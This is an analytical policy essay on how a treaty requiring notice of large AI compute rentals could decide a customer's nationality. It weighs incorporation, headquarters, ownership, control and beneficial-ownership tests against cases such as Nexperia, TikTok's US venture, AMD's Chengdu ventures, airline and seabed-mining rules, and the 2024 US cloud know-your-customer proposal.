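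A definition that starts from headquarters avoids this problem. Tencent and Alibaba are run from China, so they would count as Chinese whatever their foreign shareholders did, and the official would need percentages only for their subsidiaries. Those percentages are much easier to find, because a group usually owns its subsidiaries outright or in large, stable blocks.

### Nexperia

Nexperia mass-produces simple chips, many of them for cars. It is registered and headquartered in the Netherlands, and Wingtech, a listed Chinese company, owns all of it. Nexperia is therefore Dutch under the incorporation test but Chinese under the outbound rules, because a company headquartered in China holds more than 50% of it.

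BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 but did not list Nexperia, which therefore kept its access to American goods. When the Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, Wingtech's restrictions extended to Nexperia, although a temporary licence still allowed many transactions in allied countries. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and Nexperia was no longer covered. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia throughout this period. If a treaty borrowed its ownership test from a list like this, customers' status would change whenever another government edited the list or traded it away in a negotiation.

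Ownership and control diverged more sharply at the Dutch company Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, an order it suspended in November. In October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all the shares held by Wingtech, its Chinese owner, under a court-appointed administrator. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer vote those shares. If Nexperia had rented a large amount of compute that month, a notice sent to Beijing on the basis of Wingtech's ownership would have been misleading about who was deciding what to run.

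Court-imposed administration is rare, and a treaty could cover it with one line in the notice. But the case shows that even a 100% shareholding does not prove control.

### Checking a percentage and avoiding one

Ownership percentages have an advantage over headquarters as evidence because officials can check them against a share register, and a customer can work out before signing whether its rental will trigger a notice. Two host states that read the same register should also reach the same answer, as with the incorporation test. The law firm Davis Polk makes a similar case for OFAC's rule, which it describes as a deliberate choice of clarity over the widest possible reach.

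A customer that can predict how an ownership threshold will classify it can also change its shareholdings to get the classification it wants. OFAC accepts that a company stops being automatically blocked if blocked persons genuinely sell enough shares, outside American jurisdiction, to bring their combined stake below 50%. In the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% foreign-adversary ownership threshold in the 2024 divestiture law.

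OFAC has been moving away from a pure percentage test for this reason. In March 2026 it published guidance on sham transactions, with warning signs such as a transfer to a relative, a price no ordinary buyer would get, or a former owner who still helps to manage the property. Davis Polk argues that this makes the 50% line much less reliable, because OFAC may now treat a company as blocked when a sanctioned person can still direct it. OFAC had already penalised firms that relied on legal advice based on its published rule. Davis Polk's concern about fairness is reasonable, especially since many of the warning signs also fit innocent transfers. A notification treaty could treat transfers with more suspicion, because notifying a government about a customer does less harm than freezing the customer's assets.

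The owners of listed shares change every trading day, and recalculating a listed customer's nationality that often would be impossible and of little use. As with headquarters, the treaty could apply the test on the day the customer signs the rental, and it could require a new calculation only when a holder publicly reports crossing the threshold. Under OFAC's rules, property frozen in American hands stays frozen even if the blocked owner's stake later falls below 50%. Similarly, a rental that required a notice at signing could keep requiring updates until it ended, so that H couldn't stop them by selling a few shares halfway through a training run.

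H could still reduce its stake in J before the contract. J's local partner could buy another 25%, leaving H with 24%, which is below the 25% line. H would get a smaller share of J's profits, but it could keep the right to appoint the chief executive and veto the budget.

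## Control without a majority, and joint ventures

Even if H cut its stake in J to 24%, a control test could still link J to China. Under this test, a company belongs to the state of whoever can decide its important matters, whether through shares, votes, contracts or appointments. The drawback is that an official has to read J's agreements and judge from them who controls J.

### A London company with German directors

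English judges worked out a control test during the First World War, in a case brought by Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), which was registered in London and sold German tyres in Britain. Its German parent held 23,398 of its 25,000 shares. German subjects held all the others except one, which belonged to the company secretary, who was born in Germany and had become a British subject in 1910. All the directors were German, and all were in Germany after war broke out in 1914. That October, the company sued the carmaker Daimler for about £5,600 owed for tyres. Daimler argued that paying would be trading with the enemy, which was a crime.

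The lower courts ordered Daimler to pay Continental because Continental was an English company, whoever owned it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed their decision in *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916) on the narrow ground that Continental's secretary had no authority to start the lawsuit. Lord Parker acknowledged that this was enough to decide the case but went on to consider when a British company could count as an enemy, and three other judges agreed with him.

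Lord Parker reasoned that a company has no home or loyalty of its own, so a court has to look at the people who act for it and at those who can "make and unmake" them. A British company could therefore take on an enemy character if the people actually in control of it lived in an enemy country, or lived elsewhere but took instructions from enemies. The shareholders' nationality was only evidence of who might be giving instructions. He didn't want every trader to have to count a company's German shareholders, and he thought only Parliament could set a fixed percentage.

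Two judges rejected this approach. Lord Shaw pointed out that a government inspector had been initialling all the company's cheques since the war began, and that no money could reach the German shareholders until the war ended. He considered a company that the British state supervised this closely to be British. The same disagreement over whether to look at who directs a company or who regulates it comes up again in the law of the sea.

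The ruling left ordinary businesses unsure whom they could pay. Five days later, according to Hansard (1916), a member of Parliament asked the government to publish a list of all firms under enemy control. The minister replied that the decision didn't necessarily affect every business under supervision. A data centre operator would face much the same uncertainty, since it could hardly tell from a rental contract who instructs J's managers.

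### What counts as an important matter

The rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States define control much more fully. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, from the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines it as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", even if nobody uses that power. Important matters include selling the main assets, moving research facilities, approving the operating budget, entering significant contracts, and appointing or dismissing senior managers. For most AI start-ups, a large compute rental would surely be a significant contract.

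An official looking for control could start with these signs:

| Sign | How it can give control | When it proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Special voting shares | a small shareholder can outvote everyone else | the extra votes apply only to minor questions |
| Vetoes | the holder can block budgets until it gets one it likes | they only protect the value of a minority stake |
| Appointments | managers answer to whoever can replace them | the holder fills one seat on a large board |
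| Loans | the lender must approve spending or can turn debt into votes | it is an ordinary bank loan |
| Sole supply | the supplier can stop the business by withholding chips or software | the company could easily buy elsewhere |
| Contracts | an agreement hands over decisions or profits | the agreement covers routine services |

In the regulation's worked examples, a shareholder with a small stake can control a company if it has certain powers over the company's decisions. A foreign fund with 7% of an American company's votes controls it if the fund can also terminate the company's significant contracts. Another foreign investor holds 9% of the shares and has control because it can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives. A third holds 13% and appoints one of seven directors, but has no control because its other rights are only standard protections for minority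 shareholders. These include a veto over selling the whole company and a right to buy new shares to keep the investor's percentage from falling.

Several parties can control the same company. For example, two investors might each hold 49% of a partnership while a manager holds 2%. If the manager decides everything, it alone has control. If each investor can veto major investments and choose who represents the partnership on the boards of the companies it invests in, all three have control.

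The law firm Pillsbury calls the committee's approach "functional" and says it "eschews bright lines". This works for the committee because it interprets its own rule and the investor must accept the result. A treaty has no single interpreter unless its members create one.

### Control through contracts alone

The contracts that let a Cayman company control a Chinese internet business without owning its shares follow a standard pattern. The web portal Sina used it to get around China's limits on foreign ownership for its American stock market listing in 2000, and hundreds of companies have since copied the structure:

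1. The founders set up a Cayman company, which sells shares to foreign investors.
2. The Cayman company owns a subsidiary in China, usually through another company in Hong Kong. The subsidiary provides technical services, which foreigners may own.
3. Chinese citizens, often the founders themselves, own a separate company that holds the restricted licence and runs the website.
4. The subsidiary signs contracts with the licensed company and its owners.

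The contracts give the subsidiary the control and profits that shares would normally provide. The licensed company's owners give the subsidiary their votes by power of attorney, grant it an option to buy their shares, and pledge the shares as security. The licensed company pays most of its profits to the subsidiary as service fees. American accountants call such a company a variable interest entity.

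For a Chinese group, the control test and the share register will often both show Chinese nationality, because the Cayman company's managers and the licensed company's owners are Chinese. They give different results when a foreign group uses the same contracts. For years, Amazon told its investors that Chinese nationals wholly or partly owned the companies that operated its Chinese shopping site. An ownership test would have classified those companies as Chinese, although in practice the business belonged to an American group.

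H could also use the structure abroad. It could sell its 49% of J to the local partner and sign contracts that give H the partner's votes and J's profits. H's ownership would then be zero under every method of counting, but its control would, if anything, increase.

Control by contract is easier to lose than control by shares. In 2011, it emerged that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had moved the payment business Alipay into a company he controlled and ended the contracts that tied it to Alibaba. He argued that Chinese licensing rules required this. Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, complained that it had learned of the change only afterwards. A notice that relied on such contracts could suddenly become wrong without any change in a share register, so the treaty would have to require the customer to report when the contracts end.

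### Airlines that must belong to a country

Airlines have had to pass a control test for about 80 years. International flights depend on treaties between pairs of states, called air services agreements, in which each state names the airlines that may use the routes. Usually, each airline must be "substantially owned and effectively controlled" by the state that names it or by that state's nationals. Otherwise, the other state can refuse to let it fly. Whomersley (2023), in *Effective control*, a paper for the International Seabed Authority, traces this condition to a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain.

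An airline with a local majority can still fail the control half of the condition. Virgin America had this problem when it wanted to start flying. US law requires American citizens to hold at least 75% of an airline's votes and to have actual control of it. Britain's Virgin Group stayed within the limit on votes, but it had licensed its brand to the airline and helped to choose the chief executive. In December 2006, the US Department of Transportation provisionally refused permission. It granted permission in 2007 after the airline agreed to replace the chief executive, put Virgin Group's shares in a trust and reduce the group's influence over the board.

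Other governments have been easier to satisfy. Malaysia's AirAsia expanded by taking 49% or less of new airlines in neighbouring countries and finding local partners for the rest. The airlines all used AirAsia's name and booking system. Thai AirAsia started flying in 2004 with the Thai company Shin Corporation as the main local partner. Two years later, a group led by Singapore's state investor Temasek bought Shin, which made the airline majority foreign-owned. In response, the owners moved Shin's stake into a new holding company, 51% owned by a Thai businessman. The airline was again majority Thai on paper, although multiplying the stakes at each level gave Thai investors only about a quarter of it.

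A treaty that requires local ownership will tend to produce joint ventures in which a local partner holds 51%. J has the same ownership structure, which H wouldn't have had to invent.

Whomersley found no decision by an international tribunal that explains what effective control of an airline means. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has observed that states take varying views. A 1999 regulation of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) does define the phrase, as a simple majority of shares together with control through the board and executive management. The definition is fairly clear, but J's local partner could hold a majority of the shares while H's chief executive ran the company.

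ICAO now offers states another clause for their agreements. An airline qualifies if it has its principal place of business in the state that names it and that state has effective regulatory control over it, for example by licensing it and supervising its safety. ICAO suggests looking at where the airline is incorporated, pays tax, bases its aircraft and employs its managers and technical staff. Critics had complained that the old clause kept foreign investors out of airlines that needed money. The new clause allows investment from any country, as long as one government is responsible for safety.

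This is a sensible tradeoff for aviation, because passengers care more about who inspects the aircraft than about who receives the dividends. It would also suit a compute treaty whose only purpose was to find a government able to supervise the customer. It would not help a treaty meant to reveal who directs the chips, because Malaysia regulates J regardless of what H tells J's managers to do. The new wording also may not prevent disputes about control, since the authority in the Jetstar Hong Kong case read a control test into "principal place of business".

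### Who controls a seabed miner

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses almost the same words for companies that want to mine the deep seabed outside national waters. Such a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Under the articles set out in the Netherlands and Canada's *Introductory Note to Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026), its state of nationality must also sponsor it. If another state or its nationals "effectively control" the company, that state must sponsor it too.

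The convention doesn't define effective control, and according to Whomersley the negotiating records don't explain it either. The phrase has been important for The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, because Nauru sponsors its subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga sponsors another, Tonga Offshore Mining. If the Canadian parent effectively controls them, Canada should arguably be a sponsor as well. Both subsidiaries also explore areas that the convention reserves for developing states and companies they effectively control, and a Canadian-controlled company could not claim those areas.

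States have argued over two readings of "effective control". Under the regulatory reading, the controlling state is the one with legal power over the company, and the *Briefing paper on Effective Control* (2024) explains that this depends mainly on where the company is registered. On that basis, Nauru controls Nauru Ocean Resources. Under the economic reading, the controlling state is the home of whoever ultimately controls the business, in this case Canada.

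Whomersley uses shipping law to argue for the regulatory reading, expecting similar words in one convention to have similar meanings. The convention also requires a state to effectively exercise control over ships that fly its flag. In the *Virginia G* case, an international tribunal found that Panama did this by requiring the right documents and safety inspections. The Spanish nationality of the ship's owners did not affect that finding.

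The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2023), an alliance of campaign groups, argues that the convention treats effective control as a separate test from registration, which already determines nationality. It says the International Seabed Authority has nonetheless looked mainly at registration when granting contracts.

The coalition seems to have the better argument. The articles on mining refer to control by a state "or its nationals", and private citizens can control a company only through shares, contracts or appointments, not by regulating it. The article on ships concerns a state's own duty to supervise, so it is weak evidence of what control by a private person means. Whomersley acknowledges that lawyers add the word "effective" so that judges will look at the position in practice as well as in theory.

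By late 2025, the dispute had changed but was still unresolved. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the intersessional working group on Effective Control* (2025) records one proposal based on the power to direct a company's affairs and another based on "meaningful economic ties". Some delegations worried about shell companies and "countries of convenience". Others feared that a strict definition would shut developing states out of seabed mining, because few have their own mining companies and they depend on foreign partners.

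In July 2026, the Netherlands and Canada proposed a "factual approach" instead. Under the draft in their *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026), the controller is whoever can ensure that the company follows their instructions about work on the seabed. The controller does not need power over purely financial decisions. Nauru could be the controller if a contract or law let it overrule the Canadian parent's instructions and it had working agencies able to do so. A law that only requires the company to obey its permit would not be enough.

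The draft is stricter than the American rule about what counts as control. Informal influence counts only if it amounts to a right to give instructions. Family ties, economic dependence and use of a company's assets don't count by themselves. Being a company's sole supplier would therefore usually not show control, even if the supplier could put the company out of business. The draft also allows only one controller at a time, which the Netherlands and Canada infer from how the convention describes control by another state.

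This rule makes sense for sponsorship, where someone must be responsible for damage, but a notification treaty doesn't need it. Even the sponsorship system allows two states for one company.

Delegates broadly supported the factual approach, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records questions they left open. One asked what happens if a parent company overrules the state of nationality, and others asked about companies with two possible controllers. The draft ends with a note that states still have to decide how far to look at parent companies and the individuals behind them, which is the main question in The Metals Company's case.

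The International Seabed Authority therefore still has no agreed definition, although it has discussed the issue since 2014. Negotiations on the mining rules will resume in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Meanwhile, the authority has given Nauru Ocean Resources another five years to explore.

The same group's American subsidiary has also applied to the US government for permission to mine many of the same areas. This route is outside the convention, which the United States never joined. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. The International Seabed Authority opened an inquiry into whether the group was still keeping to its contracts, and the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries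 sued over how the authority was conducting it. On 18 July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the authority to respect the companies' procedural rights.

The lawsuit happened to produce the kind of notice a compute treaty would need. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that the tribunal's registrar notified Nauru, now officially called Naoero, on the day Nauru Ocean Resources filed its case. Nauru sponsored the company, so it could also take part in the hearing. Canada, the parent company's home state, would have had to rely on the general note sent to all the convention's members three days later.

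### AMD's two ventures in Chengdu

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own and run together. It is the hardest kind of customer to assign to a country because the partners usually split the shares, board seats and technology in different proportions.

In 2016, the American chip designer AMD set up two joint ventures in Chengdu with a Chinese company, THATIC, later renamed Hygon. AMD agreed to license its processor designs to the ventures for $293 million plus royalties. AMD held 51% and THATIC 49% of the first venture, which kept the licensed technology and arranged for a factory to make the chips. The second venture, which designed chips for the Chinese market and sold them, was 30% owned by AMD and 70% by THATIC.

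Under a 50% ownership threshold, the first venture was American and the second was Chinese, although neither could do much without the other. The incorporation and headquarters tests make both of them Chinese. AMD owned 51% of the first venture but reported that it didn't control it. It told investors that it did not consolidate either venture, because it lacked the power to direct their sales, manufacturing and product development on its own.

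The US government did not treat the first venture as American either, even though AMD held a majority stake in it. In June 2019, BIS put both ventures and their Chinese partner on the Entity List, out of concern about Chinese supercomputers with military uses.

Suppose the second venture wanted to simulate a new processor and the first one rented the compute. An official who looked only at who owned the customer's shares would notify Washington about a project for a company that was 70% Chinese. Under a control test, the official would at least have to ask who decides what the two ventures do, and AMD's accounts suggest that AMD did not decide alone.

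### TikTok's American business

TikTok's American joint venture raises the same problem in the opposite direction, because the company is in the United States and the minority partner, ByteDance, is Chinese. ByteDance has 19.9%. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took 15% each, and other investors, including affiliates of some of ByteDance's existing shareholders, took the remaining 35.1%.

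No shareholder has a majority, so the venture has no parent company in the simple sense. Americans hold most of the seven board seats, and the chief executive of TikTok's global business holds one. The venture looks American by both shareholding and board seats.

It is harder to say who controls the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. ByteDance developed it and licensed it to the joint venture, which retrains it in Oracle's data centres on data from American users. The venture also decides which content to remove. Other TikTok companies that ByteDance still controls kept the advertising and online shopping business in the United States. When the outline of the deal became public, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, warned that a licence might leave the new company dependent on ByteDance's technology.

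The terms of the licence determine whether such dependence amounts to control. If ByteDance can only collect a fee, it has little power over the venture. If it can withdraw the algorithm or must approve changes to it, it can decide an important matter with less than a fifth of the shares. A contractual power like this could count as control under the American definition. Under the seabed draft, dependence would not count unless ByteDance also had a right to give instructions.

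It would help for a compute treaty to determine the customer's nationality separately for each rental. If the joint venture rents chips to retrain the algorithm and its own managers decide how, the notice should describe an American customer. If a ByteDance company rents chips in the same data centre to place advertisements, the customer belongs to ByteDance's group, even though both programs serve the same app. The seabed draft uses a similar test, which depends on who directs the mining and disregards purely financial decisions.

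### J under each test

The ventures come out differently under almost every test:

| Test | AMD's 51% venture | AMD's 30% venture | TikTok's US venture | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | China | China | United States | Malaysia |
| Own headquarters | China | China | United States | probably Malaysia |
| Parent with most votes | AMD | THATIC | none | local partner |
| Ownership, 50% threshold | United States | China | probably United States | Malaysia |
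| Ownership, 25% threshold | United States and China | United States and China | probably United States | Malaysia and China |
| Control, US definition | probably both | China, perhaps both | United States, perhaps also China | Malaysia and China |

(The ownership rows treat H as Chinese because its managers work in Beijing.)

H fairly clearly controls J under the American definition, because it appoints J's chief executive and can veto the budget. Both subjects are on the definition's list of important matters, and the veto is not one of the standard protections for minority shareholders. H would still control J with a 24% or 9% stake. The local partner probably has control as well, because its 51% lets it decide whatever H can't block. J would then belong to both China and Malaysia. A treaty that used this definition would send China a notice, while one that used the incorporation test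 or the 50% ownership threshold would not.

J is much harder to classify under the seabed draft, which allows only one controller and doesn't treat a shareholder's right to put one representative into senior management as control by itself. H's lawyers would argue that the chief executive is only one manager, that a veto can only block decisions, and that the partner's majority decides everything else. An official could answer that the chief executive chooses what J trains, and that H could use its veto to deny resources to any project it disliked. The official would probably win if H can also dismiss the chief executive. If H can only make the first appointment and the board decides after that, the partner has a better claim to be the controller.

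Lord Parker's question helps here because it concerns whom the managers need to satisfy. A chief executive who worked for H before joining J and expects to return to H will probably listen to H, whatever the terms of the shareholders' agreement. But that is a guess about somebody's career, which an official would find hard to defend to another government.

### Two governments and one shareholders' agreement

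The most serious objection to the control test is that it depends on judgement, and rival states will judge differently. The judges in *Daimler* disagreed even though they came from one country and had the same facts. The American and Chinese governments would also have something to gain from the result. If a common body adds up each country's compute, Washington would want J's chips counted as Chinese, while Beijing would want them counted as Malaysian. They might well take the opposite positions on TikTok's joint venture. Beijing could claim that ByteDance's licence entitles China to a notice, and Washington would answer that the company is American.

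That swap might restrain them a little, because a government that argues for a wide meaning of control over J will face the same argument when the customer is TikTok. But states can still argue for a wide meaning in one case and a narrow one in the other, so a treaty shouldn't depend on them being consistent.

International aviation expanded enormously over decades even though states never agreed on what effective control of an airline means. The old treaty clause still worked because it let each state act on its own opinion, by refusing the airline or letting it fly. Most states let most airlines fly because they wanted the same treatment for their own. A state that should receive notice of a compute rental has no similar power. If the notice is never sent, the state has nothing to refuse and may not know that the rental exists.

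An international panel could decide instead, as the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission would under the draft standard. The Commission has 41 members, and several delegations in July thought it would need more experts in company law. A panel may be workable for a few mining contracts that last for years, but a training run could easily end before the panel had reviewed J's shareholders' agreement. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China letting such a panel make the final decision on which AI companies are Chinese.

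A more practical approach is for officials to report specific rights without using the word "control". The treaty could list perhaps ten, such as appointing or dismissing the chief executive, blocking the budget, approving large contracts or withdrawing essential software. The customer would have to hand over the agreements that contain these rights, much as the seabed draft requires mining companies to disclose their articles of association, share register and any debt that could be converted into votes. If a foreign company held one of the listed rights, the host state would notify that company's country and name the right. American and Chinese officials should be able to agree that clause 14 lets H choose the chief executive, even if they never agree that H controls J.

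A fixed list of rights would miss some arrangements that the control test would catch. H's lawyers could look for an unlisted right that gave H the same control, such as a loan that H can call in at a day's notice. The American definition avoids this by adding "other means" to the end of its list. A treaty could add the same words and let any member ask the host state to look at an unusual arrangement, which the host state would have to answer within a few weeks. Disputes would then be limited to unusual arrangements, though they would probably be as bitter as the objection predicts.

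## Beneficial owners

J's agreements can show that H chooses the chief executive, but H is also a company that somebody directs. The beneficial ownership test continues up the chain to natural persons. It would lead from O or J through H to H's founder.

A treaty that defines a customer's nationality by its beneficial owner needs one rule for finding that person and another for assigning the person to a country for notification. A company is registered or headquartered in a particular country, but its beneficial owner may have ties to more than one, as when a founder has a Chinese passport and a home in Singapore.

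### From shares to a person

Most countries take their definition from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 covers companies. As FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains, countries must give their authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really owns them. The usual search has three steps:

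1. Look for people with a controlling ownership interest. Each country sets its own threshold, which can be no higher than 25%.
2. If nobody meets the threshold, or if it is doubtful that those who do are really in control, look for people who control the company by other means, such as contracts or the power to appoint the board.
3. If there is still nobody, record the person who holds the most senior management position.

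For O, the result of the first step depends on whether a country counts shares or votes. Multiplying the shares gives the founder 20% of O, which is below the threshold. But the founder has enough votes in H to direct everything H owns, so an official who counts votes finds the founder at the first step. An official who counts only shares should find the founder at the second step.

Taking the steps in order can miss the person who controls a customer, as J shows. Suppose J's local partner, with 51%, is an individual. The founder's share is only 9.8% after multiplication, so an official could record the partner, see no reason for doubt and stop. The EU's 2024 regulation on money laundering prevents this by requiring a search for control alongside the search for ownership, even if somebody already meets the threshold. A compute treaty should do the same, because the person who chooses what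 J trains may not be the one who receives most of its profits.

### The founder's passport and home

American rules already disagree about people like H's founder. The outbound investment rules go by citizenship, so they count the founder as Chinese. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts data transactions with people tied to certain countries, including China. It goes by where an individual primarily lives, so the founder's passport alone would not be enough. (The rule also covers employees of companies based in those countries, so the founder would still count if H paid a salary.)

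Export rules add two more methods of determining a person's nationality. When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's stricter rules for military technology count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident.

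| Rule for assigning a person to a country | Answer for H's founder |
|---|---|
| Citizenship, as in the outbound rules | China |
| Main residence, as in the data rule | Singapore |
| Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Singapore if the founder became a permanent resident there, otherwise China |
| All citizenships, past and present, plus permanent residency | China, and Singapore if the founder is a permanent resident |

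Citizenship is easy to check because it is printed in a passport, but some people have more than one citizenship. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, is a citizen of South Africa, Canada and the United States. If a treaty counted every citizenship, Malaysia would have to tell the South African and Canadian governments about xAI's rentals, although neither has much to do with the company.

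An owner's citizenship can also change while the business stays the same. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another citizenship automatically loses the Chinese one. If H's founder became Singaporean, a citizenship rule would stop linking H to China, even though its managers were still in Beijing. Several Caribbean states sell citizenship for a few hundred thousand dollars, a small expense for someone renting thousands of chips.

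In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice refused to give full effect to a quickly acquired citizenship. Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, weeks after the war began, he applied for citizenship of Liechtenstein, which waived its requirement of three years' residence. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy alien and seized his property. The court held that Liechtenstein could not bring a claim against Guatemala for him because he had no real connection with Liechtenstein. The International Law Commission has since declined to make such a connection a general requirement, so drafters who want the requirement in a treaty should include it expressly.

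Tax treaties have a more practical method for people resident in two states. Under the OECD's model treaty, officials first ask where the person has a permanent home. If there is one in both states, they look at where the person's personal and economic ties are closer, then at where the person usually stays. Citizenship comes after these tests, and if it doesn't settle the question, the two governments have to agree.

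If the founder's only home is in Singapore, this method gives Singapore straight away. If the founder also keeps a flat in Beijing, where the family lives and the business is run, China has a good claim. The method normally produces one country, which would help a treaty that adds up each country's compute. But it requires officials to look into the founder's private life, and the founder could influence the result by moving house, which is much easier than moving H's executives.

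Residence is probably a better rule than citizenship if the notice should go to a government that can summon the person. Singapore, for example, can summon a Chinese founder who lives there. But China can still put pressure on a citizen abroad, especially one with relatives or a business in China, so the notice could state the person's citizenship as well.

If the treaty went only by the founder's residence, H would count as Singaporean although its managers are in Beijing. And a Shenzhen company would count as American if an American bought most of its votes, even if it kept the same managers and engineers. The beneficial owner's country is therefore a poor replacement for the headquarters test, though it is useful as an addition.

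### Companies without a beneficial owner

No natural person ultimately owns a state-owned company, so an official who follows FATF's steps mechanically will end up with a senior manager, whose nationality can be misleading. Emirates, the airline owned by the government of Dubai, had a British president, Tim Clark, for more than 20 years. His nationality would be a poor reason to notify the UK when Emirates rents compute. A treaty should end the search for an owner when it reaches a government and assign the company to that state.

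A similar problem arises with large listed companies. No individual holds 25% of Microsoft, so the search would end with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, an American citizen who was born in India. His citizenship happens to give the expected answer, but Microsoft would count as Canadian if its board replaced him with a Canadian.

FATF's standards let banks skip identifying the beneficial owners of companies listed on a stock exchange that requires adequate disclosure of ownership, and of those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. This saves a lot of pointless work when the purpose is to catch money launderers. In a compute treaty it would create a gap, because if H were listed, O would not have to name anybody. The treaty could allow the exemption but require O to identify H and the location of H's headquarters.

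Trusts are harder because they divide ownership between several people. Suppose the founder, as settlor, transfers the shares in H to a trust. A trustee in Jersey legally holds the shares, the founder's children in California are the beneficiaries, and a lawyer in London is the protector, with power to replace the trustee. FATF covers trusts in Recommendation 25, which it revised in February 2023 and explains in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024). Its definition of a trust's beneficial owners includes the settlor, trustee, protector and beneficiaries, as well as anyone else who ultimately controls the trust.

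This breadth makes sense for money laundering rules, since any of these people might be hiding or receiving the money. A compute treaty that copied it might require notifying Singapore, the United States and Britain about H's trust, and perhaps Jersey too. The children may be too young to make any decisions about compute. A better test would be who can tell the trustee how to vote the shares, or replace a trustee who refuses. If the founder kept those powers, the founder's country is the relevant one. If only the London lawyer can replace the trustee, an official would need to read the trust deed and find out whose wishes the lawyer follows.

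### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

The United States came close to requiring much of this information from cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The proposal followed two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to others. The second, from October 2023, required reports when a foreign person used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

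BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who "exercises substantial control" over a customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Meeting either test was enough, so a provider would have had to name both a passive investor with 30% and a founder with most of the votes. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

Each provider would have written its own identification programme. It would have collected enough information to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, it could stop there. Otherwise, it would have had to verify who they were before opening the account, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew their true identity. For a foreign company, the minimum information was:

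- its name, principal place of business and the law under which it was formed
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the places from which it would use the service
- the source of payment, such as a bank account or card number
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to access or manage the account, with dates and times

The provider would have collected similar details about each foreign beneficial owner, including a home or business address. It would not have had to ask for citizenship, and BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

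The proposal could work without citizenship information because its main question was whether somebody was a US person. BIS's definition included citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese citizen visiting California would have counted as a US person. That definition is enough for a provider to determine whom it must verify, but not for Malaysia to determine which government to notify.

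If O had opened an account with an American provider under these rules, its file would have shown a Singapore company whose beneficial owner had a Singapore address. The provider might have seen the founder's Chinese passport while checking identity, but it could have chosen a method that didn't involve a passport. The best evidence of a link to China would probably have been the login records, if engineers in Beijing used the account. For F, the best evidence would have been the payment details, because the ownership form would name the nominee but H would be paying the bill.

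BIS also dealt with resellers, who rent compute and sell it on. American providers would have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and to end the relationship within 30 days if a reseller didn't fix its failures. Providers would also have had to keep customer records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and to tell BIS each year how often they had failed to verify a customer. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners. But a foreign subsidiary of an American provider did not count as an American provider, so a data centre in Malaysia could have fallen outside the rules if a local subsidiary ran it.

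The training reports to BIS would have given the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run.

Industry groups and researchers objected. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses and on users who value their privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version had already warned that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. This objection is weaker for large AI rentals, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for a week and can pay with a stolen card, while a customer that wants thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract and make large payments.

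BIS doesn't seem to have finished the rule. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had been the basis for the training reports. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centre customers uses the headquarters test instead.

### What ownership registers contain

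An operator can ask O to name its beneficial owners, but someone has to check the reply. Many governments now keep registers that could help, but according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023), FATF's revised Recommendation 24 requires countries to combine several ways of collecting ownership information. For example, a government may compare what a company filed with what its bank knows.

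The registers that matter for H and its customers are mostly closed to the public:

| Register | Relevant company | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | O | public authorities |
| Malaysia | J | mainly public authorities |
| Cayman Islands | H | public authorities, and people who show a legitimate interest |
| United Kingdom | none | anyone |
| United States | none | mainly public authorities |

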